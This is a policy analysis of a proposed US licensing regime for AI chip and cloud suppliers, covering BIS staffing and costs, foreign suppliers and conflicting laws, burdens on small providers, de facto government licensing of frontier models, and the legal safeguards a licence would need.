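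The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has fewer than 200 special agents. They handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). According to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), The Atlantic reported in November 2026 that three or four agents at a time had been guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce said the assignments were temporary and cited threats against him.

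About a dozen of the agents work abroad. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, a figure that may include other staff or vacant posts. In fiscal 2025 BIS made 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries, and officers stationed abroad did 88% of them. If there were twelve officers, they averaged about 135 checks each, more than one every two working days. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks came before the goods shipped. A supplier licence would require far more advance checks, since its purpose is to examine a firm before it trades.

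The administration has asked Congress to raise BIS's budget from $235 million to $450 million in fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, said the money would more than double the enforcement unit, from 299 posts to 669, and put 65 officials abroad. He asked for no increase for the supply-chain office, which is busy with a rule on Chinese and Russian technology in cars. That office does the work closest to supplier licensing, so even the full increase would leave BIS without staff to license suppliers.

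### Two estimates of the work

A narrow regime might cover about 20 firms, mainly the chip and memory makers, chip designers, cloud providers and server assemblers that frontier developers depend on most. Assemblers belong on the list because they handle many chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the assembler Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China.

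A wide regime would also cover every provider with more than 100 chips, which means between 600 and 6,000 operators worldwide. The hours in the table are assumptions.

| Work per firm | Large supplier | Smaller provider |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting key persons | 10 people, 200 hours each | 5 people, 100 hours each |
| Owners, contracts and debts | 2,500 hours | 400 hours |
| Site inspections | 1,500 hours | 100 hours |
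| Total before licensing | 6,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Supervision each year afterwards | 2,000 hours | 200 hours |

Nevada's casino investigations, which usually cost $50,000 to $1 million, offer a rough check. If the state's investigators bill about $150 an hour, that pays for 330 to 6,700 hours, and both totals fall within that range.

The next table assumes that one official does 1,600 hours of casework a year and that the regulator wants to examine every firm within two years. The cost per post, $469,000, is BIS's 2025 request of $106 million divided by the 226 enforcement posts it was meant to create.

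| Firms covered | Hours before licensing | Staff for the first two years | Cost per year | Staff for supervision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 large suppliers | 120,000 | 38 | $18 million | 25 |
| The same, plus 600 providers | 720,000 | 225 | $106 million | 100 |
| The same, plus 6,000 providers | 6.1 million | 1,900 | $900 million | 775 |

The narrow regime is affordable. Even if every investigation took three times as long, the regulator would need about 113 people, roughly the number of posts in BIS's supply-chain office. The widest regime would need more than three times BIS's entire staff, and it would still need almost 1,000 people if the hours for smaller providers were halved. Most of those people would investigate companies that have never dealt with a frontier developer.

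Fees of about $1.8 million for each large supplier could pay for the narrow version. Hiring would probably be harder than funding. Former Commerce officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, left in 18 months. The firms under investigation could offer such people much higher salaries.

### Suppliers in other countries

Six of the 20 or so firms are headquartered abroad: ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC and Foxconn in Taiwan, Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, and the cloud provider Nscale in Britain. An American licence could cover their American subsidiaries, such as TSMC's factories in Arizona. But American inspectors cannot enter a factory in Taiwan without permission or make a Korean director hand over his bank statements, and American agencies cannot close a foreign business that operates lawfully in its own country.

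The United States has other ways to control what foreign firms make. BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign product in two main situations:

- It contains more than a set share of controlled American parts by value, normally 25%. For some chip-making machines, any American part is enough.
- A factory made it with certain American technology, software or equipment. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule.

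In 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to require a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In December 2024 BIS used the same rule to control sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory that Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea.

In 2023 BIS claimed control over some of ASML's older machines because they contained American parts. The Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for those models in 2024 and took over the decisions. Licensing by the home government is the best model for foreign suppliers, since that government can enter the factory and enforce its own order. But the allies still disagree. According to BIS's annual report, chip-making equipment is the main area where their controls fall short of American ones.

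These rules all depend on a product and its destination, so none of them covers a firm's directors or debts. BIS could perhaps make a supplier's suitability a condition of exporting chips made with American tools. But TSMC would know that refusing it would do more damage than BIS could accept.

**Conflicts with foreign law.** Suppose an American regulator orders SK hynix to hand over customer records from its factory in Wuxi, China. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Without that approval, SK hynix would have to break one country's law or the other's, and it has billions of dollars of equipment in Wuxi. Under rules from 2021, China can also forbid companies to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and Chinese customers who lose business as a result can sue companies that comply anyway.

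Europe's objections would be milder. EU data-protection law generally does not recognise a foreign agency's demand for personal data unless an international agreement supports it, which would make it hard to collect files on ASML's directors. A separate EU regulation forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the EU could extend it to chip controls.

Governments can also retaliate without going to court. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power over major decisions at Nexperia because it feared that the chip maker's Chinese owner would move its technology to China. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, car makers ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. The same month, in a trade truce with China, BIS suspended for a year a rule extending the Entity List to companies that listed firms own. A supplier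 licence that depended on owners' nationality would face the same pressure.

Alternatively, each government could examine its own suppliers and share the findings. But Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, and South Korea's state pension fund is a large shareholder in both Samsung and SK hynix. Both governments would be judging companies that they partly own and that their economies depend on. An American regulator could reasonably accept a Dutch or Taiwanese security inspection that followed an agreed standard, but it should be more careful about accepting either government's judgement on whether a company could survive a financial crisis.

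### Whether licences would protect the largest suppliers

The main economic objection to licensing is that big firms can afford it and small ones cannot. On the estimates above, Nvidia's fee would be $1.8 million, which it earns in about two minutes. Examining a small provider would cost about $290,000. An operator renting out 100 chips at $3 an hour earns at most $2.6 million a year, so the fee would be at least 11% of its revenue.

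Licensing delays may do more harm than the fee. AI chips stay in service for about five years, so a new provider that bought them before applying could lose a fifth of that time to a one-year investigation. If it applied first, lenders might refuse to finance a business that could not yet legally trade. CoreWeave grew from almost nothing to a major provider in two years, and the same delay at the start might have shut it out of the market.

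BIS's rules for chip designers already favour established companies, since only newcomers have to apply for approval. Holland & Knight expects designers in countries such as Israel to face immediate disruption unless they are already approved. If licensing also reduced the number of cloud providers, each developer would depend more on those that remained, so a licence meant to limit suppliers' influence could increase it.

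The objection is much weaker higher up the supply chain. A leading-edge chip factory costs around $20 billion, so a licence fee would not keep anyone out of TSMC's market.

Exempting small operators is the simplest answer. Raising the threshold from 100 chips to 4,000 would limit coverage to the five largest operators and at most about 1,500 others, because those others own about 6 million chips in total. A small provider that stored a frontier model's weights would still need a security inspection.

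**Tiered requirements** would cover small firms at lower cost. A regulator could ask small providers only to register and file an ownership form. If officials spent 50 hours on each firm, 94 people could process 6,000 firms in two years, while full investigations would take almost 1,900 people. Registration would also give the government a list of operators.

**Temporary licences** let firms trade while they wait for a full one. To keep a company like Megaspeed from abusing a temporary licence, the regulator could cap how many chips a firm may buy under it. A cap of 1,000 would allow an honest start-up to open and would have stopped Megaspeed long before it imported billions of dollars of hardware.

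Recognizing other regulators' findings would mostly help large firms. Amazon already has security clearances and undergoes inspections by financial regulators, whereas a start-up has no earlier findings to submit.

Small firms also need someone to explain the rules. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, writes that BIS is focusing on enforcement and engaging less with industry. BIS did answer 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, almost 5,000 more than the year before, though the increase may be partly because the rules had become more confusing.

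### De facto licensing of frontier models

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States already licenses frontier models without a licensing law. It bases this argument on a sequence of events in 2026.

On 2 June President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

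The think tank concludes that the president now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. It fears that he could favour a company in which his family has invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's output. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that companies have no published rules to follow and no clear way to appeal.

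The administration says the framework is voluntary. Under the June order, nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The framework may well be voluntary in law, because the export controls come from a 2018 statute and not from the order. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its product for refusing to cooperate is not choosing freely. That this pressure persuaded OpenAI is an inference from the dates, since OpenAI described the limited release as part of its continuing engagement with the government.

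Suppliers face similar pressure. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, although the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. That month the government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel, which competes with several of the companies that BIS licenses. Warren notes in her letter that the United Arab Emirates gained licence-free access to advanced chips for G42, an Emirati AI company, after Emirati investments of hundreds of millions of dollars in Trump family cryptocurrency ventures. She has not shown that the investments led to the access, and the administration gives a military partnership as its reason.

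Outsiders can't easily test such claims because the law keeps export licence applications confidential. When BIS takes a year to decide, it may be acting carefully, doing someone a favour or short of staff.

A supplier licence could reduce or increase political discretion. It would replace private requests with published criteria and written decisions, which a company could challenge. It would also give officials a new threat against firms that now need no permission to sell in their own country. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how Congress writes the law.

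### What courts would require of a licence

Mark and Scher discuss licences for AI models, but much of their analysis also applies to suppliers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to letting the government set up a licensing system without a new statute. Mark and Scher write that, read generously, the Act might let the president make cloud providers prioritise customers the government has vetted, or turn away those it has not. The Act's power to collect information, which President Biden's reporting rule relied on, might also support an order to report large training runs. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for defence, not to restrict access to them, so Mark and Scher consider it too risky to rely on.

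The First Amendment is a smaller obstacle for suppliers than for developers. Mark and Scher consider hardware to be outside its scope, while they think it probably protects training algorithms and the text that people produce with AI models. If a licence restricts speech, courts generally require four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing it
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
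- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Nevada's casino rules would fail at least two of these tests, because the applicant must prove its own suitability and cannot appeal a refusal in court. A state can license slot machines on those terms, and a chip licence on the same terms might survive a First Amendment challenge. But Congress could not safely let the regulator tell Amazon which models to host. The supplier's licence would then in effect license its customers' models, and a developer could sue on the ground that the condition restricted speech.

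Mark and Scher also explain why a rule's details need supporting evidence. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. A regulator that set the threshold at 100 chips would therefore have to justify that number, which would be hard if its stated aim were to find secret training runs.

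White House review of a draft licensing rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take another 90. That is up to eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Complex rules can have 180 days of comment, which brings the total to about a year. Congress can shorten the process, and agencies can skip public comment for rules on military or foreign affairs, or in an emergency.

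The delay is a greater problem for models than for suppliers, because a new model may appear every few months while TSMC has been the leading foundry for years. The chip thresholds go out of date faster, but a statute could let the regulator adjust them each year by a published formula without starting over.

Existing suppliers would need some protection. Mark and Scher expect few due-process problems with licensing but advise lawmakers to define exactly what a licence holder is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Amazon and Nvidia already sell to developers lawfully, and a law that stopped them until they passed an investigation would halt much of the industry. Congress could give every current supplier a provisional licence on the first day and require notice and a hearing before the regulator could revoke it.

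### Limiting the regulator's discretion

The Center for American Progress proposes compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override for government restrictions on models. Disclosure and court review would also suit restrictions on suppliers. An override would be less useful there, because Congress would rarely act in time to save a small cloud provider.

A statute should list the only grounds on which the regulator may refuse a licence. These should include ownership, security, finances and past violations, but not a supplier's public statements, its political donations or the opinions that appear in the output of its customers' models. The regulator should publish its reasons for each refusal, leaving out trade secrets and intelligence, and keep a record of every contact with the White House about a particular company. A court could then compare the reasons with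 the record, as Judge Lin did when the Pentagon acted against Anthropic.

Licensing deadlines need consequences for when the agency misses them. BIS already has a legal limit of 90 days, and companies still report waiting for more than a year. The sponsors of a bill on the delays call for more transparency to Congress and industry (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Issa introduce bipartisan bill to address historic backlog*). Approving suppliers automatically after a deadline would be dangerous, because a front company could get a licence simply by waiting. A better rule would let the applicant ask a judge to order a decision by a fixed date and keep trading under its provisional licence until then.

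An independent commission would be harder for a president to direct than the Commerce Department. But fixed terms protect commissioners less than they once did, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. The licensing system would therefore have to rely more on court review to limit political discretion. Congress would have to provide for that review expressly, because it exempted BIS from the general law under which companies challenge agency decisions.

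Officials who decide on licenses, and their families, should not own shares in a supplier or its competitors. Congress would also have to deal with the government's stake in Intel. It could require the government to sell the shares, or have an independent trustee hold them, before an agency decides whether Nvidia or TSMC is fit to hold a license.
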